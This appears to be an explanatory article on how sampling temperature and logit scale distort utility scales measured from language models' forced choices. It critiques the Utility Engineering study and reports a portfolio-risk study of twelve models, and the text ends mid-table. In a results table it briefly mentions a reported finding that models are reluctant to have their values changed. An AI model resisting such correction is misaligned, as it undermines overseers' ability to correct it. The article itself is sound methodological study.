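# How sampling temperature and logit calibration distort preference scales measured in language models

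## How choice probabilities become a utility scale

A utility scale assigns each outcome a number. Larger numbers mean the chooser prefers the outcome more, and the difference between two numbers shows how strong the preference is. Psychologists and economists have estimated such scales for people since the 1920s, often from choices between pairs of things. Researchers now use the same methods on language models. They ask a model to pick one of two outcomes, work out the probability of each answer, and convert those probabilities into a difference in utility.

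Converting choice probabilities into utilities is safe only for some purposes, because preference is not the only thing that affects the probability of an answer. The probability also depends on the decoding temperature, which the researcher usually sets, and on how strongly training has concentrated the model's answers in general. A model that picks one outcome 98 times in 100 may have a strong preference, or it may equally have a mild preference and either a sharp output distribution or a low temperature setting.

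### One forced choice

Suppose a prompt tells a model that a town library has some money left over. Option A keeps the library open for one more hour a week, option B changes nothing, and the model must reply with a single letter.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Before it emits a token it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software divides each logit by the temperature T and then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scaled scores and divides each by their sum, so that they become probabilities:

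P(A) = exp(u_A / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

Here u_A is the logit of the token "A", and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. P(B) has the same denominator, so dividing P(A) by P(B) removes it. Taking logarithms leaves

log [P(A) / P(B)] = (u_A − u_B) / T

At temperature 1, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the logit gap, u_A − u_B.

If the logit gap is 2 and, for simplicity, the two letters share all the probability, then at T = 2 the log-odds are 1 and the model chooses A 73% of the time. At T = 1 the log-odds are 2 and the share rises to 88%. At T = 0.5 the log-odds are 4 and the share is 98%. The logits are the same in all three runs, and only the divisor T changes. In the limit as T approaches zero, the model picks A every time, whether the gap is 2 or 0.02, which is why Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, say that only the ranking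 of the options survives in that limit. When T is high enough, every token in the vocabulary becomes about equally likely, including those that do not answer the question.

A little probability always goes to tokens other than A and B, usually more at higher temperatures. Researchers discard the unusable replies and count only the A and B answers. The formula still holds because the odds between A and B do not depend on the scores of other tokens.

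A researcher can measure the logit gap in two ways. Some models expose their log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities they assign to each token. At temperature 1, subtracting the log-probability of B from that of A gives the exact gap from a single pass through the model, without sampling. If the developer hides the log-probabilities, the researcher has to estimate the gap by running the prompt many times, taking the logarithm of the ratio of A answers to B answers, and multiplying by the temperature T.

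Counting answers gives a poor estimate of the utility gap when the model almost always chooses the same option. With a true gap of 2 and T = 0.5, fifty runs should give about 49 answers of A, which implies a gap of 1.95. If A happens to come up 48 times, the estimate falls to 1.59, and if it comes up all 50 times, the estimate is infinite. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out more generally that when a chooser takes the best option in every problem, raising the sharpness parameter always improves the fit, and only a prior assumption about plausible values keeps the estimate finite.

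### Thurstone's noise and Gumbel's noise

The statistical models that researchers fit to such data come from work on people, who also choose inconsistently. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each object has a fixed scale value, that a random disturbance shifts this value on every occasion, and that the person picks the object whose shifted value is higher. In his Case V, the disturbances are independent and follow the same normal distribution. The probability of choosing A over B is then Φ((u_A − u_B) / (σ√2)), where u_A and u_B are the scale values, Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ is the standard deviation of each disturbance.

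The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 gives every object a positive strength and sets the probability of choosing A over B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a utility, this probability is a logistic function of the difference between the two utilities, just as softmax over two tokens is a logistic function of the difference between their logits. Economists call the version for more than two options the multinomial logit, following Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s.

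Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed how the two families are connected. If Thurstone's normal disturbances are replaced with disturbances from the Gumbel distribution (which Yellott calls the double exponential), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, so Thurstone's model gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities. For pairs, the normal and Gumbel versions make almost identical predictions. Yellott also showed that other distributions can yield the logistic curve for pairs, but only the Gumbel yields Luce's choice probabilities once the experiment includes menus of three.

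He gave an intuitive reason for singling it out. Someone choosing one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should presumably be just as likely to choose coffee when offered ten identical servings of each. Among models of Thurstone's type, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this.

For people, the shape of the noise is a guess. For a language model that draws its token by softmax it is a mathematical fact, which Buchanan and Foster state as a proposition. Draw an independent number from the standard Gumbel distribution for every token, multiply each by T, add it to that token's logit and pick the largest total: the tokens come out with exactly the softmax probabilities. Softmax sampling is therefore a logit model whose systematic utilities are the logits and whose noise scale is the temperature. In a study of shoppers the systematic part is hidden and the analyst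 must infer it, whereas an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, displays it. (The proposition covers only the randomness of decoding. If a researcher also varies the wording of the prompt, that adds variation of some other shape.)

Fitting the normal version to choices that a softmax generated hardly affects rankings, but it starts to affect magnitudes near certainty. Choice shares of 73%, 88% and 98% correspond to logit gaps of 1, 2 and 4. On a normal scale, they correspond to gaps of 0.62, 1.18 and 2.10 standard deviations of the difference. The largest gap is therefore four times the smallest on the logit scale, but 3.4 times on the normal scale.

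### Only κ/T shows up in the choices

So far the logit has stood in for utility, and the two need not have the same unit. Buchanan and Foster write the logit of an answer as u = κV + ζ. V is the utility of the outcome, κ is the scale factor, meaning how many logits one unit of utility is worth in that model, and ζ is a shift common to all the tokens that could answer that prompt. The shift cancels when one logit is subtracted from another, and the log-odds become

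log [P(A) / P(B)] = (κ / T) × (V_A − V_B)

Choices depend on κ and T only through their quotient, the effective scale. No amount of choice data can separate this scale from the size of the utilities, because multiplying every utility and the noise by the same positive number c leaves the chosen option unchanged on every draw. Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that this is because utility has no units.

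Two imaginary models, Alder and Birch, each choose between the extra library hour and no change and, in a separate prompt, between ten new books and no change. Alder's logit gaps are 2 for the hour and 1 for the books, and Birch's are 4 and 2.

| Model | Logit gap, hour | Logit gap, books | Picks hour / books at T = 1 | Picks hour / books at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 | 1 | 88% / 73% | 73% / 62% |
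| Birch | 4 | 2 | 98% / 88% | 88% / 73% |

Both models value the hour at twice as much as ten books, so if value is proportional to the number of books, one hour is worth twenty books to either model. At the same temperature, Birch's choices are far more consistent than Alder's, but the two models become indistinguishable when Birch runs at T = 2 and Alder at T = 1.

The logits show that Birch's preference for the library is twice as strong as Alder's only if κ, the number of logits per unit of utility, is the same in both models. If κ is 1 in Alder and 2 in Birch, their utilities are identical and Birch's scores just rise more steeply with utility. Using log-probabilities removes sampling error and the effect of T, which the researcher generally knew already, but it does not remove the effect of κ.

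The formula also assumes, as Buchanan and Foster state, that κ stays constant from prompt to prompt. Suppose Alder's κ were 2 in prompts about opening hours and 1 in prompts about books. Its logit gaps of 2 and 1 would then come from two outcomes that it valued equally, and the two-to-one ratio would be an artefact of the change in κ. The logit gap can also include effects unrelated to the outcomes. Position bias, a tendency to choose an option for its label or its place in the list, adds a term to the gap, which researchers try to remove by presenting every pair in both orders.

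### The same problem in studies of people

Econometricians met this difficulty when they began to compare groups. In a survey, commuters or shoppers choose among described alternatives, and a logit model estimates a coefficient for each attribute. The analyst may then want to know whether one city's residents care more about price than another's. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, warned that marketing researchers were making such comparisons without noticing that the unit of the utility scale depends on the noise. Two data sets with identical true utilities but different error variances produce coefficients of different sizes. Swait and Louviere proposed a test that first allows one data set's coefficients to be a multiple of the other's, then checks whether any differences in taste remain.

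Jordan Louviere and Thomas Eagle wrote in *Confound It!* (Sawtooth Software conference proceedings, 2006) that each coefficient a logit model reports is the taste coefficient divided by the standard deviation of the error, up to a constant. In their example, a traveller chooses among three buses that differ in time and cost. With the scale at 1, the choice probabilities are 0.506, 0.186 and 0.307. With the scale at 0.2 and the same tastes, they are 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. A reader who saw only the second set would probably infer that the traveller has little preference among the buses.

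Louviere and Eagle also argued that noise is unlikely to be constant. Respondents with weak literacy skills choose more erratically. In an experiment on island holidays by Chelsea Wise, choices were least variable when the packages listed only brand and price, and more variable when they listed further attributes. The slope of the response to price changed along with the variability. The variability also differed between price levels, so a price coefficient in those data mixes dislike of paying with changes in how consistently people chose. Louviere and Eagle therefore listed willingness to pay among the estimates that can go wrong. It is a ratio of coefficients, and a ratio cancels scale only when both coefficients share the same scale.

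*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig et al., 2010) describes a model that gives each consumer individual tastes and an individual scale, on the idea that some people's choices are more random than others', and compares it with simpler models on ten data sets. Many later users took the fitted scale parameter as a measurement of scale differences, separate from taste. Hess and Train reject that reading because, in the usual form of the model, a single parameter has to account for every reason why a person's coefficients might be large or small together. For example, people who like incentives may respond strongly both to rebates on efficient appliances and to cheap loans. That pattern raises both coefficients at once, just as low noise would, so the scale parameter includes its effect. Their objection seems decisive, since it rests on the algebra and more data would not change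 it.

The analyst can test a narrower claim, that the groups share their preferences and differ only in scale. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, set out the usual steps. The analyst fits a separate model to each group, then fits the pooled data twice, first with one set of coefficients and one scale, then with one set of coefficients and a separate scale for each group. If the last model fits about as well as the separate models, the analyst concludes that the claim holds. For Alder and Birch, the procedure would give a shared set of preferences and a relative scale of 2, which is a fair summary as long as nobody reads the 2 as strength of feeling.

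Random choice gives coefficients of zero, and the coefficients of any set of preferences also approach zero as the scale shrinks. Davis and colleagues showed in simulations that an analyst could therefore wrongly accept that a sample choosing at random and a sample following a real utility function had the same preferences at different scales. They illustrate the problem with a survey of 318 people about compensating for damage to marine life, in which 68 respondents appeared to have answered at random. Similarly, a language model that answers mostly haphazardly could be mistaken for one that shares a coherent model's preferences at a smaller scale. Analysts can guard against this error by first checking that each group's choices respond to the attributes at all, and by reporting the coefficients at each group's own scale.

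### Choosing a unit

The data do not supply a unit, so the researcher has to choose one. Most software sets the scale to 1 and lets the coefficients absorb it. Bierlaire points out in *Derivation of the logit model*, a teaching note, that the scale still exists even though the data cannot identify it, and that this matters when someone applies the estimated model in a specific context. The coefficients reflect the noise of the setting in which they were estimated, so estimates from a language model at T = 1 will mispredict the same model's choice frequencies at T = 0.3 unless the user rescales them.

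Fixing one coefficient is a more informative convention. Buchanan and Foster, who study choices between financial portfolios, set the coefficient on expected return at 1, so the coefficient on risk is the amount of return the model gives up to avoid a unit of risk. In the logits, the slope on return is κ, and the slope on risk is −κ times the risk-aversion coefficient, where κ, which they also estimate, converts utility to logits. Dividing one slope by the other eliminates κ, and also T when the data are sampled choices. They can therefore estimate risk aversion in the same unit for open-weight models, whose logits they record, and commercial models, whose answers they have to sample. The estimate becomes very unstable if return barely affects a model's choices, because the division is then by a slope close to zero.

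An even simpler way to get a trade-off ratio is to find the point of indifference. Suppose Alder chooses between the extra hour and some number of books in a single menu, and we gradually increase the number of books. At twenty books the utilities are equal and the log-odds are zero, so Alder picks each option half the time at any temperature and for any κ. Birch also splits evenly at twenty books. Position bias can still shift the crossing point, so the menu has to appear in both orders.

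Another convention fixes the sum of the weights. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer from a user's pairwise choices how much weight that user puts on different qualities of a generated text. In their model, the log-odds of preferring one text equal the weighted difference in quality scores divided by a temperature. They estimate this temperature along with the weights, and it is unrelated to the decoding temperature. Doubling both the weights and the temperature would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so they require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. The same constraint gives both Alder and Birch weights of two thirds on the hour and one third on the books, with an effective scale of 3 for Alder and 6 for Birch.

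Helzner fixes the ends of the scale instead, setting the worst consequence at 0 and the best at 1. With the library outcomes, both imaginary models would have utilities of 0 for no change, 0.5 for the books and 1 for the hour, and a parameter he calls sensitivity would be 2 for Alder and 4 for Birch. He proves that, in general, multiplying the utilities by some factor has the same effect on choices as multiplying the sensitivity by that factor. He also cautions that sensitivities from two experiments are comparable only if both use the same set of consequences, because otherwise the interval from 0 to 1 means something different in each.

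These conventions make the estimates well defined, but the normalised values show only what a model values relative to other things, not how strongly it values anything. A model with very weak preferences about the hour or the books would still get utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, or weights of two thirds and one third, as long as its small logit gaps were in a ratio of two to one. The leftover parameter would reflect the weakness of those preferences, together with any effect of training on the general steepness of the model's outputs. Comparing leftover parameters across models therefore can't separate strength of preference from steepness.

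Helzner also warns that "temperature" can mean two things. The inverse of his sensitivity is a temperature in the fitted choice model, which differs from the sampling temperature that a user sets. A model sampled at T = 1 can easily have a fitted temperature of 0.25, as Birch does on his scale.

### Calibration and sharpness

For factual questions, there is a standard for choosing the temperature. The model should be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is correct. Among the answers to which it assigns 80%, for example, about 80% should be right. If it assigns 95% to answers that are right 70% of the time, its probabilities are too extreme, and an engineer can raise the temperature until they match its accuracy.

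Sharpness is how concentrated the probabilities are, and it can be measured without an answer key. A distribution of 98% to 2% is sharper than one of 73% to 27%, whatever the question. In a quiz, the key shows whether the model's accuracy justifies its sharpness, but the library prompt has no key. Buchanan and Foster argue that when the ends of an economic choice conflict, no option is correct in the abstract, and preference settles the trade-off. Helzner distinguishes scoring decisions against a list of correct ones from asking whether the decisions are consistent by some stated standard. Choices about the library can be tested for consistency, but they cannot be overconfident in the sense that a quiz answer can.

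Adjusting the temperature until a model's choices match people's does not measure how strongly the model prefers an option. If 60% of residents would take the extra hour, a researcher could adjust the temperature until the model chooses it 60% of the time, but the result would only be a forecast of the residents' votes, though possibly a useful one. Tuning the temperature on quiz questions does not measure preference strength either. It corrects the relation between scores and accuracy on those questions, and the algebra does not tie that relation to κ.

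For preference questions, a sampling temperature of T = 1 is a convention. Buchanan and Foster hold T at 1 because this leaves the logits as training made them. It does not put two models on a common scale, because post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can multiply every logit gap by the same factor without changing any rankings or trade-off ratios.

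## Utility Engineering: what a temperature check can and cannot show

In *Utility Engineering*, a prominent large-scale study from the Center for AI Safety, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. They concluded that larger models have coherent values, and that some of those values are alarming. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that temperature made almost no difference to the fitted utilities, but the statistic they used cannot detect a change of scale.

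### From forced choices to fitted utilities

The outcomes are 500 short sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt presents two of them as observations about the state of the world, asks which implied state the model would prefer, and tells it to answer with only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, then swapped the two outcomes and ran it ten more times. They pooled the twenty answers for each pair. If a model always answers "A", regardless of which outcome is in that position, the pooled result is an even split and counts as indifference.

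Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of them, roughly 7%, and chose most of these adaptively. They began with a random set of pairs in which each outcome appeared twice, and fitted utilities to the answers. In each later round, they asked about up to 500 untested pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far, then refitted. Pairs with similar utilities are the most useful to ask about because the current fit predicts them worst.

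The fit is Thurstone's model with an extra freedom. In Case V every disturbance has the same standard deviation, whereas here each outcome has its own mean μ and its own variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

That makes 1,000 parameters for 500 outcomes. The mean is the number that the study reports as an outcome's utility.

Choices alone do not fix the unit or the zero point of such a scale, so the fit needs a convention for both. Utility Engineering does not state one in its description of the method. Its robustness checks use random utilities between −3 and 3, which it describes as the scale of its real results. Five hundred normally distributed numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would cover about that range, so the fit probably standardises the means, though the range alone does not prove it.

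Standardising would give the means the same spread in every model and at every temperature, whatever the effective scale κ/T, so a sharper model would get smaller variances instead of larger utilities. Alder and Birch, the two imaginary models of the previous section, would have identical means, and Birch's σ values would be half of Alder's. If the convention fixed the typical σ instead, Birch's means would be twice Alder's. Someone who compared the two models' utilities without knowing the convention could conclude either that their preferences about the library are equally strong or that Birch's is twice as strong.

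Mazeika and colleagues point out a separate problem with comparing models. Their prompts do not specify the starting state of the world, so each model supplies its own baseline. If a model's baseline already includes a cure for cancer, the model may give a low utility to the news that cancer has been cured. They saw little such distortion in practice, but recommend a common baseline for future work.

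### Exchange rates

The claim about American and Japanese lives rests on a second fit. For each good X, such as lives in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of several quantities N and drew a logarithmic curve through them:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

The curve often fitted very well, and "Utility Engineering" left out any good for which the mean squared error exceeded 0.05. An exchange rate is the quantity of one good that has the same utility as a given quantity of another. When two goods have the same slope a, one unit of X is worth exp((b_X − b_Y) / a) units of Y.

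Exchange rates are trade-off ratios and don't depend on the unit, so a uniform change in temperature or in κ should not move GPT-4o's rate of ten to one. (The cut-off of 0.05 is less robust, because it is in squared units of utility. Unless the fit standardises the utilities, a sharper model would lose more goods to this rule than a flatter one with the same preferences.)

Small errors in the utilities are a bigger threat, because the formula exponentiates them. Suppose the slope is 0.2. A rate of 10:1 then corresponds to a utility difference of 0.2 × ln(10), or about 0.46. An error of 0.14 in that difference is hard to see on a scale from −3 to 3, but it doubles or halves the rate, so the estimate could be anywhere between 5:1 and 20:1.

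Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found large movements of this kind when they varied the task surrounding the choice. They elicited utilities for 50 outcomes from five models, which made their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad ordering across categories of outcome survived, but rankings within categories varied considerably, and the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. With a slope of 0.2, a shift of only 0.18 in utility would produce that factor. Exchange rates can therefore be much less stable than the ordering they come from, even though a change of scale doesn't affect them.

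The original prompt's wording also leaves some doubt about what the exchange rates measure. The model has to choose which state of the world it would prefer, given an observation. News that doctors have saved ten people in some country may also be evidence of how many were ill there, and the fitted utility would then include the model's reaction to that.

### The temperature test

Mazeika and colleagues tested their choice of temperature on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They refitted the utilities at different temperatures, and the resulting means had a Pearson correlation above 0.99 for both models. The number of samples had a larger effect on GPT-4o's means, so they concluded that sample size affects the estimates more than temperature does.

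A Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line, however steep the line is. If Alder's utilities for no change, the books and the library hour are 0, 1 and 2, and Birch's are 0, 2 and 4, the correlation is exactly 1. So if a higher temperature had halved every fitted utility, the test result would have been the same. If the fit standardises the means, the change would instead appear as a doubling of every σ, which the test would miss because it compared only the means. Checking for a change of scale would take one more number, either the slope of the line between the two lists or the ratio of the typical σ at one temperature to the typical σ at another.

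The softmax formula also predicts the high correlation for single-letter answers. Whatever the model prefers, changing the temperature rescales all the logit gaps by the same factor, so the fitted means should correlate closely across temperatures, apart from sampling error and some distortion from pooling the two orders. The test therefore mainly shows that the estimation gives consistent results from noisier and cleaner data. A model with very weak preferences could also pass it, given enough samples.

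A correlation above 0.99 is good evidence that the broad ordering holds and that the relative distances are roughly right, but it leaves more room for distortion at the extremes than one might expect. If we compress a set of normally distributed utilities so that the step from 2 to 3 standard deviations is half the size of the step from 0 to 1, the compressed utilities still correlate with the originals at 0.997. Even replacing each utility with its percentile rank, which discards the original spacing altogether, gives a correlation of 0.977.

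A high correlation also leaves room for local errors. When two standardised lists correlate at 0.99, individual outcomes typically sit about 0.14 standard deviations off the line, which was enough to double an exchange rate in the earlier example. Fitting a curve through several quantities averages out part of that scatter, but computing the exchange rates at each temperature and comparing them would be a better test of whether they are robust to temperature.

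### Which of the study's results depend on scale

Many of the findings in *Utility Engineering* come from statistics that do not depend on the scale's unit, such as exchange rates. The last column of the table shows the effect of doubling κ/T, ignoring sampling error.

| Finding | Statistic | Effect of doubling κ/T |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates between goods | Quantities with equal utility | None |
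| Discounting of delayed money | Delayed sum at which choices split evenly | None |
| Similarity between models' values | Cosine similarity of utilities | None |
| Reluctance to have values changed | Correlation between the size of a reversal and its utility | None |
| Departure from expected utility | Mean absolute error, in units of utility | Doubles, unless the fit standardises the utilities |
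| Decisiveness | Average share of the more frequent answer | Rises |

The finding about decisiveness is the most exposed to the problem. Mazeika and colleagues call decisiveness average confidence and find that it rises with capability. They interpret the rise as emerging completeness, meaning that larger models have a definite preference over more pairs. At T = 1, Alder's average confidence on its two library menus is 81% and Birch's is 93%, though the two models make identical trade-offs. Larger models may well have more definite preferences, but they may also just have steeper outputs, and average confidence would rise in either case.

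The evidence for coherence is stronger, because predicting which of two outcomes a model will choose more often doesn't require a unit of utility. Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to make this prediction for GPT-4o on pairs they had left out of the fit. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for an artificial model that answers at random.

The random model's average confidence was 58.7%, not 50%, because twenty coin tosses rarely split ten and ten. The binomial formula gives almost the same number, 58.8%. So for any model that is nearly indifferent, part of the measured confidence comes from the small sample.

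### What twenty answers can resolve

Small samples hide differences between strong preferences. An answer with a true probability of 0.95 comes up in all ten runs of a prompt 60% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.99 does so 90% of the time. Over the full twenty runs, assuming the same probability in both orders, these rates fall to 36% and 82%, while an answer with a probability of 0.999 comes up every time in 98% of cases. These three probabilities correspond to logit gaps of 2.9, 4.6 and 6.9, but a researcher who sees a unanimous pair can't tell which of them produced it.

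If the model always picks the same option from a pair, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is infinite. Comparisons with other options can make the estimate finite. Suppose the model always picks a new car over a coffee mug, but picks the car over a bicycle 15 times in 20 and the bicycle over the mug 15 times in 20. The fit can then estimate the gap between the car and the mug by adding the two smaller gaps. Adaptive selection helps because it concentrates on close pairs.

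The chain breaks if some group of outcomes loses every comparison with everything outside it. For example, the model may choose among five catastrophes inconsistently enough to determine the distances between them, but if it never picks a catastrophe over an ordinary outcome, the data put no upper limit on the distance between the catastrophes and the rest. The fitted distance then depends mostly on whichever software setting stops it from growing, which could be a penalty on large values, a lower limit on the variances or the number of optimisation steps. Free variances make this worse, because the software can also improve the fit to unanimous data by shrinking σ.

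Raising the temperature produces fewer unanimous pairs. An outcome with a logit gap of 4.6 wins 99% of the time at T = 1 and 91% at T = 2. At T = 2, all twenty answers agree in only about 15% of such pairs, and the researcher can double the estimated gap to recover its value at T = 1. Temperature 1 is therefore not obviously the best setting for measuring strong preferences from samples.

Mazeika and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that twenty answers per pair identified the utilities precisely enough, and that more answers had minimal impact. This is compatible with the sensitivity to sample size they saw in GPT-4o if most of that sensitivity lies below ten runs per order. It also fits what one would expect for the ordering of outcomes, which a few answers per pair can establish. Estimating the distance to an outcome that always loses would take far more answers.

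### Two temperature sweeps from 2026

Later studies have also varied the temperature and measured the effect on rankings. In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had their five models compare fifteen countries on six traits, some subjective (such as having better vibes) and some factual (such as life expectancy). A country gained a point for each win and lost one for each loss, and the totals gave a ranking. They repeated every comparison twenty times in each writing context. To find out how much of the variation was incidental, they reran the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with paraphrased prompts and different sampling temperatures. Paraphrasing and temperature both had far smaller effects than the writing context.

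In one way this is a harder test than the one on GPT-4o, because the models in the main experiment could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before they chose. Temperature therefore affected the reasoning as well as the final letter, and softmax no longer guarantees that each preference will keep its direction. But a ranking cannot show a change of scale, because it would stay the same even if a higher temperature moved every country's total halfway to zero.

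In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) examined whether a benchmark ranks models consistently. Its items are short scenarios with two defensible courses of action, which correspond to opposite ends of the two axes on which Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel map national cultures. A model's score on an axis is the share of its answers that fall at one end. They tested twenty models, and also tested eleven of them in Russian and at a second temperature.

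To measure stability, Didenko and colleagues ranked the models separately under each condition and computed Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). They compared it with values from randomly shuffled rankings. The order of the models remained stable across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even where absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. That figure covers all the perturbations together, so it doesn't estimate the effect of temperature alone. Because Kendall's W uses only ranks, it can't detect changes in the scale or spacing of the scores. The Pearson correlation also misses changes in scale, but it can partly detect changes in spacing.

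The raw scores in *GYROval* could in principle reveal an effect of temperature, because higher temperatures pull the share of answers in each scenario towards one half. The stability of the ranking is a real finding, since temperature can reorder models when a score averages over many scenarios. Suppose one model has a logit gap of 0.5 in the same direction in every scenario, while another has a gap of 4 in that direction in three quarters of the scenarios and a gap of 4 in the opposite direction in the rest. At T = 1 the first model scores 62% and the second 74%. At T = 0.25 they score 88% and 75%, so their order reverses even though their logits are unchanged. A benchmark that reports average choice shares at a single temperature therefore mixes how often a model leans one way with how strongly it leans.

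### Checking utilities against behaviour

All these tests compare one set of choices with another set of the same kind. To learn what a utility difference of a given size means, we need evidence from outside the forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues supply some by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire, and checking whether the answer is the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models chose that option more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities carry over to another format, but the check uses only the top-ranked option, so a model would get the same score whether it preferred its favourite painting slightly or strongly.

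The lottery experiment in Utility Engineering comes closer to testing magnitudes. If a model maximises expected utility, a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between the utilities of $100 and of nothing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to such lotteries and compared them with the probability-weighted averages. The discrepancy was smaller in more capable models. The result held more weakly for events whose probabilities the prompt did not state, such as the outcome of a future election. This is decent evidence on relative spacing, because probabilities give a measure of distance that doesn't come from the noise in choices. It cannot determine the unit of utility, since a halfway point stays halfway when every utility doubles.

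Evidence on other ways of eliciting values is less encouraging. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Kovač and colleagues in which models' expressed values correlated below 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task. They also cite STONIC, a reliability study of 35 configurations of open-weight models, in which the median rank correlation between a model's answers to a values questionnaire and its free-text completions of situations was about 0.04. Neither result concerns Thurstonian utilities, which may predict behaviour better than questionnaires do. But if even the ordering of values can differ between formats, the magnitudes need their own test. A researcher would have to measure something with its own unit, such as how much effort a model puts into tasks whose outcomes it prefers by different fitted margins, and check whether larger margins go with more effort.

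Training can also set the magnitudes directly, as in another experiment from *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model play six randomly drawn Americans per question. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to give each answer with a probability equal to its share of the six votes. The trained model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of new questions, up from 73.2%. A five-to-one vote corresponds to a logit gap of 1.6, and a unanimous vote to an infinite gap, which the model can only approach until training stops. To the extent that the training succeeds, a large logit gap in this model shows that the simulated citizens agreed, but not how strongly they felt, because six mild preferences for a policy produce the same target as six passionate ones.

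## Reading utilities from logits: a portfolio study of twelve models

Mazeika and colleagues inferred utilities from about twenty answers per pair. With an open-weight model, a researcher can skip the sampling and read the logit gap directly. Buchanan and Foster did this in their July 2026 study of how language models trade investment return against risk. They estimated a risk preference and a scale factor κ for each of twelve models. The risk preferences were fairly similar, but the largest κ was 38 times the smallest. That difference may not reflect the strength of the models' preferences for money at all.

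### The portfolio prompt

In each prompt, the model chooses between two options for an annual financial portfolio and must reply with only A or B. In one example, option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so the next token is the choice and the model cannot write out any reasoning first.

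The 170 portfolios had expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Buchanan and Foster estimated preferences only from pairs in which the higher return came with higher risk. They chose 680 such pairs for the seven open-weight models and 400 for the five closed ones, using an algorithm that favours pairs likely to separate the effects of return and risk. They presented every pair in both orders.

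They assume that the utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

Here μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percentage points. R, the measure of risk, is the average squared return. A positive β means the model is risk-averse. In the example above, R is 125 for option A and 544 for option B. Option B offers 7 more points of return for 419 more units of risk, so a model prefers option B if its β is below 7/419, or 0.0167.

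Utility is therefore measured in percentage points of expected return. If β is 0.004, raising the standard deviation from 20% to 30% at the same expected return adds 500 to R and lowers utility by 2 percentage points.

### Two estimators

For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster recorded the logit gap between the two labels, combined the two orders so that any constant position bias cancelled, and ran a linear regression:

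Δz = θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR + η

Δz is the corrected logit gap, Δμ and ΔR are the differences in return and risk between A and B, and η is the residual. The slope θ₁ is κ, and −θ₂/θ₁ is β. Temperature does not appear in the formula because the researchers recorded the logits before dividing them by T.

The closed models yield only answers. Buchanan and Foster asked for twenty per presentation at T = 1, and used maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. The model they fitted is

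P(A) = Λ(α + γ₁Δμ + γ₂ΔR)

where Λ is the logistic function and α absorbs the average advantage of the label A. The slopes are γ₁ = κ/T and γ₂ = −κβ/T, so −γ₂/γ₁ equals β whatever the temperature. Suppose κ is 0.4 and β is 0.005. At T = 1 the slopes are 0.4 and −0.002, at T = 0.5 they are 0.8 and −0.004, and both pairs give a β of 0.005.

Researchers can estimate only κ/T from the answers, so they have to multiply γ₁ by T to get κ. For a closed model, the estimate of κ therefore also depends on the provider applying the requested temperature.

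Temperature still affects how precisely the sampled answers determine β. A high temperature makes both slopes small relative to the sampling error, while a low one makes the answers to most menus unanimous, and such menus carry little information. In the formula for the standard error, each menu has a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. This weight is 0.25 for an even split but only 0.02 for a 98-to-2 split. For more precision, Buchanan and Foster recommend running a second round of menus near the estimated point of indifference.

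### Similar trade-offs, very different scales

The open-weight models in the study are Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's Ministral and Meta's Llama.

| Model | Data | κ | β | R² or pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Logits | 1.482 | 0.0045 | 0.977 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Logits | 0.632 | 0.0033 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Logits | 0.311 | 0.0031 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Logits | 0.249 | 0.0079 | 0.911 |
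| Llama 3.1 70B | Logits | 0.162 | 0.0048 | 0.939 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Logits | 0.098 | 0.0114 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logits | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 0.886 |
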